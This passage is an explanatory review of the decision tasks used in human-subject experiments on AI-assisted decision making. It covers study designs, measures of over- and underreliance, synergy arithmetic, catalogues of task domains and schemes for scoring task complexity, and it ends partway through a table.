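# Decision tasks in human-subject studies of AI-assisted decision making: how they are chosen and what the trends show

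## What a study of AI-assisted decisions looks like

In AI-assisted decision making, a person makes the final decision after seeing a prediction, recommendation or other output from an AI system. A judge deciding on bail may see a computed risk score, and a radiologist may see a second reading of an X-ray. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes that full automation is often unwelcome in such settings for safety, ethical and legal reasons, while purely human work can be slow and inaccurate. Keeping a person in charge looks like a sensible compromise, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions. To study how well people decide, researchers recruit participants, give them decisions to make with an AI system's advice, and measure how they use it. The field is young. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) found one article on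 how people rely on AI advice from 2018 and 31 from 2023.

Every such experiment needs a decision task, which is the kind of decision participants make. The task includes what participants see, what answers they can give and how the researchers judge those answers. A case is one instance of the task, such as one defendant's profile or one X-ray. The ground truth is the outcome or label that the researchers judge answers against.

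### A single trial

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, describe a typical trial of a common task, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The participant reads a short profile that gives the defendant's race, gender, age, number of earlier offences, the name and degree of the charge, and days spent in custody. They then answer yes or no to whether the defendant will reoffend within two years. After seeing the AI's prediction, they give a final answer, which may differ from the first. The profiles usually come from records of real defendants, so the researchers know what happened later and can mark both answers right or wrong. One recidivism experiment that Salimzadeh and colleagues analyse has 30 of these trials and seven versions, which differ in the explanation shown with the AI's prediction. Researchers can compare participants' results across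 the versions to tell whether a given explanation helps.

In the sequential design, participants answer a question before and after seeing an AI's advice. Eckhardt and colleagues trace the design to older psychological research on advice, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, hears from an "advisor" and makes a final estimate. *To rely or not to rely?* (2025) used it with a newer kind of AI system, a large language model. Its 400 participants answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. They answered each question alone, saw the model's advice, and answered again.

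In the concurrent design, the advice is on the screen from the start and the participant answers once. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe this design, in which the AI system makes a recommendation and the person either adheres to it or overrides it. Since the recommendation may be right or wrong, a trial can end in four ways. The design is simple, but when the participant and the AI both answer "yes", researchers can't tell whether the advice had any influence or the participant would have said "yes" anyway.

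Asking for a first answer removes the blind spot, but it also changes the behaviour under study, because it pushes people to think about the case before they can rely on the AI. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* had participants judge pairs of faces and varied when the AI's verdict appeared. Some participants saw it only on request, or only when it conflicted with their own judgment. Delaying and rationing the advice made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also more likely to disregard correct advice. Results from a sequential study may therefore not apply to a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start.

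Two reviews differ on how common each design is. Lai and colleagues treat concurrent advice as the usual arrangement and list only seven papers in which participants answer first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, report that 20 of their 22 studies used a sequential design and four a concurrent one, with some using both. Study designs may have changed between the two reviews, but selection surely explains part of the difference, because Raees and Papangelis kept only studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require participants to answer before seeing the advice.

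### Reliance

Reliance is what a person does with advice, while trust is how they feel about its source. A judge may distrust a risk score, for example, but still follow it because nothing better is available. Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Researchers apply those definitions in two ways. The older way compares the participant's final answer with the advice in every case. The newer way, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) set out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, looks only at cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice, because agreement may be coincidence. For a yes-or-no task, the two compare as follows.

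| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Counting every case | Counting disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
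| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |

The table omits the rare case in which a participant drops an answer that the advice supported. How a study counts the last two rows can change its result substantially. If participants already agree with the AI on the right answer in 60 cases out of 100, the older method counts all 60 as appropriate reliance, even though the advice didn't change those answers. Easy tasks will therefore produce high scores under that method. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach, so two papers that both report "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things.

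Where the answer is a number, such as a house price, researchers often use the weight of advice instead:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the AI's advice. The weight doesn't measure whether they should have moved.

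Reducing either overreliance or underreliance on AI advice often increases the other. *To rely or not to rely?* compared three interventions meant to improve how people use a language model's advice. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

### Augmentation and synergy

Reliance describes behaviour case by case. To judge overall performance, researchers compare the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's advice. Suppose these are 70%, 80% and 77%. Human augmentation means that people do better with the AI than alone, as they do here by 7 percentage points. Human-AI synergy is a stricter standard, which requires people with the AI to do better than both people alone and the AI alone. This example does not meet it, because the AI alone gets three more cases right per hundred than people with its advice.

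Some arithmetic shows where those three answers went. Take 100 yes-or-no cases, with the AI right on 80. One way to reach 77 is for participants to accept the advice on 70 of those 80 cases, and to reject it on 7 of the 20 where it is wrong. They rescue seven cases from the AI's errors and lose ten through underreliance. More generally, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $u$ the share of right advice that participants reject and $o$ the share of wrong advice that they accept. Their final accuracy is

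$$a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o),$$

which beats the AI's own accuracy only if $(1-a)(1-o) > a\,u$. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, participants must reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice. In the example they reject 35% of the wrong advice and 12.5% of the right advice, a ratio of 2.8. Against an AI that is right 95% of the time the ratio would have to exceed 19.

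Published results mostly resemble the example. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many experiments), covers human-AI collaboration in general. Across 1,955 measured effects, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, which is augmentation. Only 171 effects came with a measurement of the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, so there was no synergy on average. Most of the comparisons can't be used to test for synergy because they lack a score for the AI alone.

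### Why the task matters

The effects behind those averages vary widely. In *AutoAnalysis*, about 93% of the variation among effects reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. An earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers and looked for the sources of such differences. Much of the research had focused on adding explanations or confidence levels to the AI's advice, but neither significantly affected performance. The type of task and the relative skill of the human and the AI at that task did, though few researchers had been studying either factor.

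The choice of task strongly affects whether the inequality above holds, because it largely determines how accurate the AI can be and whether participants know anything that would help them catch its mistakes. Lai and colleagues note that a task people find hard may make them rely more on the AI from the outset, in which case the findings would not generalize to settings where people outperform the AI.

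The task also restricts who can take part. For a task like judging film reviews, researchers can recruit hundreds of crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks through an online platform. Reading a chest X-ray requires a radiologist. If researchers use crowd workers for it anyway, they are measuring how people behave when they have little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

What counts as a mistake depends on the ground truth. If participants predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and the defendant is arrested in that time only for shoplifting, a "yes" is right if the ground truth is any new arrest but wrong if it is arrest for a violent crime. A music recommendation may have no ground truth beyond the listener's taste. In that case, overreliance has no clear meaning, since no one can say which advice was wrong.

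### The reviews that count the tasks

Most of the field's own figures on how researchers choose tasks come from four reviews. The reviews' selection criteria differ enough to affect what the figures mean.

The main source on which domains researchers use is a review by Lai and colleagues, first circulated in 2021 and formally published in 2023. They searched the 2018–2021 proceedings of seven conferences, four with a strong interest in human-computer interaction and three on natural language processing. They added papers they already knew and followed citations in both directions. They included papers that evaluated human subjects on a decision task, though studies that measured only perceptions, such as whether participants thought the AI was fair, could also qualify. They excluded debugging, co-creation and games, as well as purely formative studies, which explore users' needs to guide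 a design. Even so, chess and the quiz game Quizbowl both appear in their tables. Lai and colleagues put the number of papers at over 100 in their abstract but over 80 in their method section, so any percentage calculated from their lists has an uncertain denominator.

Salimzadeh and colleagues, who set out to measure task complexity, provide a more reliable count of these studies. They searched eight human-computer interaction venues for papers published from January 2019 to August 2022 and narrowed 5,037 results to 127 full papers. They required quantitative results from people doing a decision task with an AI system's help, and excluded papers that had only interviews or questionnaires.

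The two most recent reviews, both from April 2026, share two authors. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, presented at CHI, the largest conference in human-computer interaction, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) analysed 56 studies of reliance from that field's literature and considered whether the tasks resemble real decisions. They concluded that this research largely neglects realistic decision-making scenarios. Raees and Papangelis (2026) started from 729 search results dating from 2018 onwards and kept 22 peer-reviewed papers, rejecting studies that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of answer. Their figures on participants and measures therefore describe a small, methodologically careful part of the field, and most of the papers date from 2023 to 2025.

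Adding the four totals together would count some papers twice, because Lai and colleagues and Salimzadeh and colleagues searched several of the same conferences over overlapping years. All four reviews also have little on chains of decisions, in which each choice affects the next, as when a doctor adjusts a treatment over weeks. Lai and colleagues did not exclude these, but they found that researchers commonly use discrete trials, in which a participant makes one decision about one case and then moves on to an unrelated case.

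The tilt towards human-computer interaction is harder to correct for. Eckhardt and colleagues searched more widely, in four databases, but the largest sources among their 71 articles were still human-computer interaction venues. In Scopus, a general index of scholarly literature, they restricted the first pass to subject categories such as computer science, business and psychology, and medicine was not among them. Most of these searches could miss an experiment with radiologists published in a medical journal, so the reviews may understate how often doctors take part.

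## The range of decision tasks in use

The fullest catalogue of decision tasks is still the one Lai and colleagues compiled in 2021. They sorted the tasks into nine groups, mostly by the area of life they come from. The table below gives two tasks from each group, with the group's number of papers in brackets. These numbers add up to 88, although the catalogue cites 73 papers, because some papers used several tasks and appear in more than one group.

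| Group (papers) | Task | What the participant sees | What the participant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and civic (12) | Reoffending | Facts about a defendant | Yes or no |
| | Child maltreatment | A report to a hotline | Whether the case is high-risk |
| Medicine and healthcare (8) | Diagnosis | A patient's symptoms | Whether the patient has the disease |
| | Stroke rehabilitation | Video of a patient's exercises | An assessment of progress |
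| Finance and business (15) | Income | Facts about a person | Above or below $50,000 a year |
| | Sales forecast | Facts about a US state | Its rank, from 1 to 50, by departing air passengers |
| Education (7) | Exam results | Facts about a student | A grade |
| | Dropout | Facts about a student | Yes or no |
| Leisure (13) | Speed dating | A person's profile | Whether one person would date another |
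| | Song popularity | A song | Its place in the charts |
| Professional (6) | Occupation | A short biography | One of several occupations |
| | Promotion | An employee's profile | Yes or no |
| Artificial (9) | Alien medicine | Invented symptoms | A treatment |
| | Jellybeans | A photo | How many there are |
| Generic (6) | Object recognition | A photo | The object, such as a horse or a train |
| | Review sentiment | A film, beer or book review | Positive or negative |
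| Others (12) | Fake reviews | A hotel review | Genuine or fake |
| | Body weight | A photo of a person | A weight |

The last group contains tasks that did not fit the other groups, including a content moderation task in which participants predict whether other people would agree that a comment is toxic.

### Finance and business

Finance and business is the largest group. In four of its papers, participants judge whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, based on a few facts such as age, education and occupation. The threshold comes from a dataset of US census records that researchers have long used to test machine-learning models, and Lai and colleagues call it outdated and somewhat arbitrary. It is also unclear who would need to make this judgment, since a bank that cares about an applicant's income can ask for a payslip.

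Loan tasks are closer to decisions that people actually make. In an experiment by Dikmen and Burns (2022), which Eckhardt and colleagues describe, people with no lending expertise read about an applicant on a peer-to-peer platform, where individuals lend to one another, and decided whether to grant the loan. The researchers compared these decisions with records of how the loans turned out. Those records exist only for loans that lenders granted, so the task can't test how participants would handle applicants whom lenders rejected. Eckhardt and colleagues object that borrowers often default because of outside events that the data don't cover. If a borrower with excellent finances falls ill and stops paying, granting the loan counts as a mistake in the study, even though it was the sensible decision.

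In other tasks in the group, participants estimated property prices, apartment rents or the monthly sales of a supermarket chain's stores. In one marketing task, they chose which of several emails would get the best response from customers. Binns and colleagues used several unusual cases in a single paper: freezing a bank account on suspicion of money laundering, choosing which passengers to move off an overbooked flight, and setting the price of car insurance. They simulated the AI by writing the advice themselves and presenting it as the output of an AI system.

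Researchers don't agree on whether some financial tasks have a right answer. They can score a stock purchase by the later share price, or treat it as a matter of preference because investors want different things. Eckhardt and colleagues found 12 finance and business articles, of which nine treated the task as having an objectively correct answer and three treated it as subjective. They complain that researchers use "subjective" too loosely, for anything from musical taste to guessing how many members of the public will find a painting creative, which a survey can answer.

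### Education

In most education tasks, participants forecast how a student will do. They may predict a mathematics exam grade, success in a degree programme, dropout, or failure to graduate on time. Researchers can look up all of these outcomes. In admission tasks, however, if the ground truth is an admissions committee's past decision, a participant who chooses better than the committee did gets a lower score for it.

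Lai and colleagues also class questions from the American Law School Admission Test as education tasks. Participants read a short passage and work out which of several conclusions follows from it. This has little in common with the other education tasks, in which participants judge students, because the AI system is helping someone answer a test question rather than advising a school.

### Professional and leisure tasks

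The six papers in the professional group each use a different task. Besides promotion and occupation, the tasks are sorting emails by topic, scheduling meetings, watching a computer network for attacks, and directing unmanned military vehicles. This makes it hard to check any result against a second experiment on the same problem.

Leisure tasks are either matters of taste or puzzles with a solution. In a music recommendation task, participants may see a song's title, artist and genre, listen to it, and decide whether they want to hear more. Their taste can change during the study, and the right answer changes with it. Eckhardt and colleagues mention one music experiment that recorded each decision twice after the AI's advice, because people may come to like a song by getting to know it.

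The puzzles include chess, Quizbowl, word-guessing games and identifying plants from their leaves. They have definite answers, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Predicting whether one person would date another falls between these puzzles and questions of taste. The people on the date decide by taste, but the participant's question has a definite answer, provided that the researchers know what the two people said.

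### Forms of answer

Yes-or-no questions clearly make up much of the catalogue by Lai and colleagues, who don't count how many tasks use each answer format. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eleven used a question with two possible answers, ten used a question with several, and one asked for a number; a few used more than one form. Numerical answers are probably more common in research that borrows from the psychology of advice. Eckhardt and colleagues found that 12 of 71 articles used the weight of advice, a measure designed for numerical estimates. Rankings are rare, and the main examples are the forecasts of song charts and airline passengers.

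Tasks on the same subject can take several of these forms. Researchers have asked about reoffending as a yes-or-no question, as a choice among four possible outcomes of bail, and as a likelihood from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

The form matters because it determines what a participant gains by spotting an error. With two possible answers, anyone who correctly rejects the AI's advice automatically gives the right answer. With five, they may reject the advice and still pick wrongly. The formula for accuracy in the previous section assumed two answers. For more than two it needs another term, $r$, the share of correctly rejected advice that participants replace with the right answer:

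$$a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)\,r$$

As before, $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $u$ the share of right advice that participants reject and $o$ the share of wrong advice that they accept. In the earlier example, participants accepted 70 of 80 pieces of right advice and rejected 7 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, for an accuracy of 77%. Suppose that the question had five options and that people who rejected the advice chose at random among the other four. Then $r$ is one quarter, so participants would get fewer than two of those seven cases right on average, and their accuracy would fall to about 72% even though they judged the AI's advice equally well. Comparing synergy across studies without checking the number of options can therefore mislead.

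A numerical answer allows for compromise. Someone who doubts an AI's estimate of a house price can move their own estimate halfway towards it, and may end up closer to the true price than either original estimate. A person deciding whether to grant a loan has no such middle option.

Accuracy scores on yes-or-no tasks can also hide a difference between two kinds of mistake, because they count both equally. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) describes how American child welfare specialists handle reports of suspected abuse. They either "screen in" a report, which leads to an investigation, or "screen out" the report and only record it. Wrongly screening in a report can traumatize a family and cause parents to lose their jobs, while wrongly screening one out can leave a child with an abuser.

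### Kinds of data

Participants may judge a table of facts, a text, an image, a video or a sound recording. Tables are probably the most common, because nearly all tasks on crime and lending and most tasks on students use them. Texts include reviews, biographies and exam questions, and images include medical scans and photos of birds, leaves or food. Video is rare. Eckhardt and colleagues counted two articles on general video classification, compared with eight on general images and seven on general text.

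Lai and colleagues point out that a video can take much longer to review than an image or a short text, so a study with a fixed budget can include fewer video cases. The kind of data also affects what an explanation can do. An AI system can highlight the words in a review that most influenced its prediction, and a participant can read them and judge whether they matter. The equivalent for a photo is a coloured patch over part of the image. Lai and colleagues cite an experiment in which such patches were of limited use, and suggest that people may find them noisy and confusing. A finding that explanations don't help may therefore depend on whether the task used text or images.

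### How the mix has changed

Criminal justice tasks appear to have become less common in the published counts. Of the 73 papers in the 2021 catalogue, 11 used reoffending or bail tasks. Eckhardt and colleagues, who reviewed articles published up to the end of 2023, found three on reoffending out of 71. Raees and Papangelis list one out of 22, mostly from 2023 to 2025.

Part of that drop comes from how the reviewers searched and selected studies. Lai and colleagues searched the proceedings of a conference on fairness and accountability, where reoffending scores are a regular topic. Unlike the later reviewers, they also accepted studies with no measure of reliance. The periods overlap too, since 22 of the 71 articles in Eckhardt and colleagues' review appeared in 2021 or earlier. A real decline is plausible, but these figures can't show how large it was.

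How common medical tasks appear depends heavily on how a review searches for studies. Two recent reviews searched well beyond human-computer interaction. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) collected 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on decisions supported by large language models. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) collected randomized trials in which some decisions were made with an algorithm's help and others without it.

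| Review | What it collected | Total | Medical | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Experiments, mainly from conferences on human-computer interaction and language processing | 73 | 8 | 11% |
| Eckhardt and colleagues | Studies of reliance on AI | 71 | 8 | 11% |
| Chappidi and colleagues | Papers on decisions supported by language models | 113 | 29 | 26% |
| Wang and Baiocchi | Randomized trials of algorithmic assistance | 274 | 149 | 54% |

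Medicine is a minor domain in some reviews and the main one in others, depending on where the reviewers looked for papers. The table's figures of 11% for 2021 and 54% for 2026 are therefore not evidence that medicine's share rose. Chappidi and colleagues also included papers without human participants if the system was meant for a person to use, so not all of their 29 medical papers are experiments on people.

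Domain labels are also inconsistent, both within and between reviews. Raees and Papangelis report seven studies in education, seven in business and five in leisure, which would make education and business the leading domains in recent work on appropriate reliance. But their list of tasks has five entries under education, five under business and eight under leisure. They put a nutrition task under education, whereas the 2021 catalogue puts nutrition under "others". Film reviews count as leisure in one paper and as generic in the other, and leaf identification is roughly the reverse. A reader comparing the two sets of totals could easily mistake differences in labelling for a trend.

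Two changes are more reliable because they concern the tasks themselves. The first concerns the role of puzzles. The largest category in Eckhardt and colleagues' review, with 16 articles, is "logical decision-making", which covers counting objects, playing chess, and solving mazes. They regard these as isolated experiments, useful for studying reliance in general but not for learning about any particular job.

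Language models have also arrived as advisers. Exam questions suit them well, because a model can answer in prose and the researchers have an answer key. The law school questions in *To rely or not to rely?* are an example, though a study in the 2021 catalogue had used the same exam before chatbots were in wide use. The most common tasks in Chappidi and colleagues' papers were recommending treatments, diagnosing patients, making recommendations to users, labelling data and checking facts. They argue that question-and-answer tests miss how people often use these models, in long exchanges where the person adds context and the model's role shifts.

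Studies of generative AI that use exam questions keep the format of earlier tasks, with one question, a few options and one right answer. This makes results easier to compare with earlier work but leaves out much of what is new about generative AI. Raees and Papangelis note that its output often has no fixed ground truth, and that researchers have barely begun to work out how to measure appropriate reliance on it.

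### What is rare

Hiring is the most obvious gap. Schoeffer and colleagues, in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023), cite research showing that over 55% of American human resource leaders use predictive algorithms in hiring. Yet the 2021 catalogue contains no task that asks participants to decide whom to hire. The closest tasks are predicting a promotion and guessing a person's occupation from a biography. Lai and colleagues themselves note the shortage and attribute it to a lack of available datasets. Raees and Papangelis include a more recent study that comes a little closer by using job applications.

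Studies of group decisions are also scarce, although juries, hiring panels and hospital teams all make them. One of the few experiments, by Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), compared groups with individuals on a reoffending task. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied a simpler setup in which a single decision-maker sees other people's opinions alongside the AI's recommendation. Raees and Papangelis list such second opinions among the few measures that improved appropriate reliance. However, this setup does not reproduce a meeting, where people argue, defer to whoever is senior and share the blame.

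Language models could make group tasks more common, since they can summarize a discussion or argue against the majority. Chappidi and colleagues found 11 papers that used a model to combine opinions or build consensus. But some of the groups consist of AI agents. In one emergency department system, an agent playing the doctor in charge merges the analyses of other agents.

Researchers also rarely study decisions that unfold over many steps. The exceptions include driving simulations, where an automated system steers until the participant takes over. Usually each decision is separate, so a bad answer on one loan has no effect on the next. Participants may still grow complacent or lose patience with false alarms over repeated decisions, but most studies don't measure this. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of their 274 trials dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated exposure to the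 algorithm.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, ran an experiment in which the steps depend on one another. Each of the 1,600 participants played ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, some of them burning. At each step the participant puts out the fire on one tile, and the remaining fires may spread to healthy neighbours, more easily where the trees are dense. A burning tile left alone burns out after three steps. When no fires remain, the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

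The AI system in this game rated every burning tile and let the participant choose only among those it rated close to the best, rather than recommending a single move. A setting controlled how close the ratings had to be. At one extreme the participant had only one option, the AI's choice, and at the other they could pick any burning tile, which amounted to playing alone. The AI by itself played much better than unaided participants. With the best setting, which left people a fairly narrow choice, participants did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the AI alone.

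That is human-AI synergy, which has not appeared in most experiments, though the margin over the AI is small. The researchers chose the best setting using the same games in which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Participants also could not choose tiles the system had ruled out, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with advice they could ignore. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single toy game may not represent other sequential decisions, and that such studies are expensive to run at scale; theirs cost £5,280.

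The game still has several features that one-shot tasks lack. An early mistake can do far more damage than the same mistake later, because the fire has longer to spread, whereas in a loan study every wrong answer counts the same. Participants' choices also shape the next case they see, so two people who start with the same forest will soon be looking at different fires, and one of them may face harder choices only because of an earlier error. Finally, there is no answer key for which tile was right at each step, since a good move can turn out badly if the fire jumps. The researchers could measure how well people played overall, but they could not simply count how often someone accepted wrong advice, which is how most studies measure reliance.

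## Describing a task so that studies can be compared

A task's domain is a poor guide to whether findings from one study will apply to another. Lai and colleagues pointed out that medicine covers both diagnosing cancer and annotating medical notes, which are very different decisions. They suggested instead describing each task by its risk, the expertise it requires, how subjective it is, and where its ground truth comes from. Salimzadeh and colleagues later proposed scoring tasks by their complexity, meaning how many pieces of information and steps a task involves and how much these change during the task.

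### Risk, expertise and subjectivity

A task's risk is the harm a wrong decision could do. Lai and colleagues consider most tasks in law, medicine, finance and education high-risk, and most leisure and artificial tasks low-risk. Someone deciding on bail has more reason to question an AI's recommendation than someone choosing a song, so findings about reliance on AI in low-risk tasks may not apply to high-risk ones. Lai and colleagues also cite Jacovi and colleagues' argument that researchers can study trust only when the person has something to lose.

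Most experimental tasks don't carry the risk of the real decisions they imitate. A crowd worker who wrongly predicts that a defendant will reoffend doesn't send anyone to jail. Participants in two studies labeled "high-risk" may therefore have had very different reasons to be careful. Other tasks have no clear level of risk, such as naming the object in a photo, which is harmless in an experiment but matters a great deal in a self-driving car.

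Required expertise is the training someone needs to make the decision well. People without it have little basis for checking the AI's advice. The effects of expertise are hard to separate from those of risk, because high-risk tasks usually require more expertise. If doctors reading scans use advice differently from crowd workers judging film reviews, the reason could be expertise or risk.

Expertise also comes in several kinds. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of about 40 studies of AI systems that help people analyse data, distinguishes knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI. A radiologist may know tumours well but not know how to interpret a model's confidence score. Ziadeh and Knoche report that domain experts can often decide from the raw data. These experts have less use for explanations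 of individual recommendations and care more about how the model works overall.

A task is subjective if people can reasonably disagree about the right answer. Advice may still help them, but accuracy is not a suitable measure of how well they did. Most of the tasks that Lai and colleagues surveyed are objective, since most researchers want to measure performance. A small change in the question can make a subjective task objective. For example, choosing a film to watch is a matter of taste, but the task becomes objective if people instead predict which film will earn the most. Lai and colleagues give the toxicity of a comment as an example of a subjective judgment, but the toxicity task in their catalogue has an answer that researchers can check.

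### Discovery and emulation

The fourth characteristic, whether a task is a discovery or an emulation task, applies only to objective tasks. In a discovery task, the ground truth comes from events outside human judgment, such as whether a defendant reoffended. In an emulation task, the ground truth is human judgment, such as the name people give to the object in a photo. The terms refer to the purpose of the AI system, which may be to discover patterns people have missed or to emulate something they already do well.

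People are often poor at discovery tasks. In experiments on fake hotel reviews, they did little better than guessing. An AI system can help more in such a task, but its mistakes are harder to catch, because a surprising pattern may be a real regularity or an accident of the data. In emulation tasks, human performance is the upper limit. Lai and colleagues therefore think these tasks are a poor choice for studying AI assistance, since an improvement may only mean that crowd workers made fewer careless mistakes.

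Discovery tasks make up most of their survey, but *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) classifies most language-processing tasks, such as question answering, as emulation. Its examples of discovery include predicting which messages will become popular and which film quotes people will remember.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, examined what the distinction means for explanations. Researchers usually compute an explanation from the model alone. If a person has already seen the case and the model's prediction, the explanation adds information about the model but none about the true answer. The person can connect the two only by using their own knowledge.

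Their example is an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic. The AI labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with this label, but can't judge whether the association makes sense. A human reader can, and would be suspicious if the model highlighted an irrelevant word. Chen and colleagues prove, within their framework, that human-AI synergy is impossible in a discovery task unless the person has some relevant knowledge of this kind. They assume that in an emulation task the person already knows the right answer and can see at once whether the AI is wrong, so an explanation of a single prediction adds nothing.

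The proof assumes that people use all the information they have. Real participants get tired and misread things, so an explanation might still help them by pointing out something they overlooked. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated AI. When they anonymized the information so that participants could not use their intuitions about the task, participants agreed with the AI's predictions more often. This result fits the theory, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't directly test their theorems.

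Lai and colleagues define emulation by the source of the ground truth, whereas Chen and colleagues define it by whether people know the answer perfectly. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ on a cancer scan that a panel of radiologists has labelled. The task is emulation under Lai and colleagues' definition because human judgment supplies the ground truth. If the participants are crowd workers, who don't know the answer perfectly, it is closer to discovery under Chen and colleagues' definition. If a biopsy supplied the label instead, the task would be discovery under both.

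A doctor's job can include both discovery and emulation tasks. Lai and colleagues classify finding prostate cancer in an MRI scan as discovery, because doctors can't observe the truth directly, but judging whether a heart rate is abnormal as emulation, because doctors apply an existing standard. Chen and colleagues describe the two types as ends of a spectrum and let researchers decide where a task belongs. Readers can check that decision only if the paper reports where the labels came from.

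### Four tasks compared

The table applies the four characteristics to familiar tasks. The last column uses the source of the ground truth to separate discovery from emulation.

| Task | Risk | Required expertise | Subjectivity | Discovery or emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | High | High; judges normally decide | Objective | Discovery |
| Reading cancer images | High | High; specialist doctors normally decide | Objective | Discovery with biopsy labels, emulation with doctors' labels |
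| Music recommendation | Low | None | Subjective | Does not apply |
| Object recognition | Depends on the use | None | Objective | Emulation |

The table separates music recommendation from the other tasks, and a researcher would have good reason not to apply a finding about songs to bail decisions. But predicting reoffending and reading cancer images with biopsy labels have the same description in every column. Lai and colleagues ask whether results on medical diagnosis generalize to bail decisions. Their four characteristics, which they don't present as a complete list, aren't enough to answer that question.

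One omission is whether people can check the AI's advice. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), they can do so only if they know enough about the task to recognize a good solution. In a maze, anyone who knows what a valid path looks like can trace the AI's route and see whether it runs into a wall. A participant told that a defendant will reoffend has no equivalent way to check. Both tasks are objective, so the distinction between objective and subjective tasks doesn't capture this difference. Expertise captures only part of it, since even an experienced judge can't verify a prediction about the next two years.

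### Counting information and steps

Salimzadeh and colleagues based their scheme on a much older theory from research on organizations. Wood, in *Task complexity* (1986), divided any task into products, acts and information cues. The product is what the person ends up with, which here is the final decision. Acts are the steps they take, and information cues are the facts they use. These give three kinds of complexity:

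- Component complexity is the number of distinct information cues.
- Coordinative complexity is the number of steps.
- Dynamic complexity is how much the cues or steps change during the task.

The scores describe the task and ignore the person doing it. A defendant's profile is as complex for an experienced judge as for a student, even if the judge finds it much easier. Wood's theory combines the three scores in a weighted sum:

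$$TC_{\text{overall}} = \alpha\,TC_{\text{component}} + \beta\,TC_{\text{coordinative}} + \gamma\,TC_{\text{dynamic}}$$

Here $TC$ is task complexity, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each kind counts. Choosing the weights would mean deciding, for example, how many extra facts are as demanding as one extra step. Salimzadeh and colleagues saw no clear basis for this, so they report three separate scores.

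The worked example is the reoffending trial from the first section. The defendant's profile contains seven facts, and the AI's prediction brings the number of information cues to eight. The participant makes a first decision, reviews the prediction and makes a final decision, which is three steps. Nothing changes during the task, so it scores 8 for cues, 3 for steps and 0 for change.

Other information about the AI adds to the component score. A confidence level and the model's overall accuracy each count as one cue. Explanations also count, because participants have to read and understand them. Highlighting the most important features adds one cue. Telling participants what would have to change for the AI to reverse its prediction adds two, because they learn both which features matter and what the new values would be. Salimzadeh and colleagues don't count tutorials or questionnaires. If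 a study has several versions, they score the one that tests its main idea, which is usually the most complex.

An interactive explanation can raise the score much further. Some let participants change the values in a profile and watch how the prediction responds. Salimzadeh and colleagues then count every combination of features as a separate cue. Each of $n$ features can be in or out of a combination, which gives $2^n$ possibilities, or $2^n - 1$ without the empty one. The component score already includes the $n$ single features, so the extra amount is

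$$2^n - 1 - n$$

They record this amount as dynamic complexity because the number of cues depends on what the participant explores. With the seven features in the reoffending profile, it is $128 - 1 - 7 = 120$, which includes 21 pairs, 35 groups of three, and so on up to the single combination of all seven. An eighth feature would raise it to 247. A participant seems unlikely to examine nearly that many combinations, and the score is the same whether someone tries two changes or fifty.

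### How complex the tasks are

Salimzadeh and colleagues applied these rules to the 127 papers in their review and found a mean component score of 6.9. They based the bands for this score on the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold five to nine items in short-term memory. They based the bands for steps on the spread of the step scores.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
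| Information cues | Below 5: 33.7% of tasks | 5 to 9: 40% | Above 9: 26.2% |
| Steps | Below 5: 25.9% | 5 to 50: 56.8% | Above 50: 17.2% |

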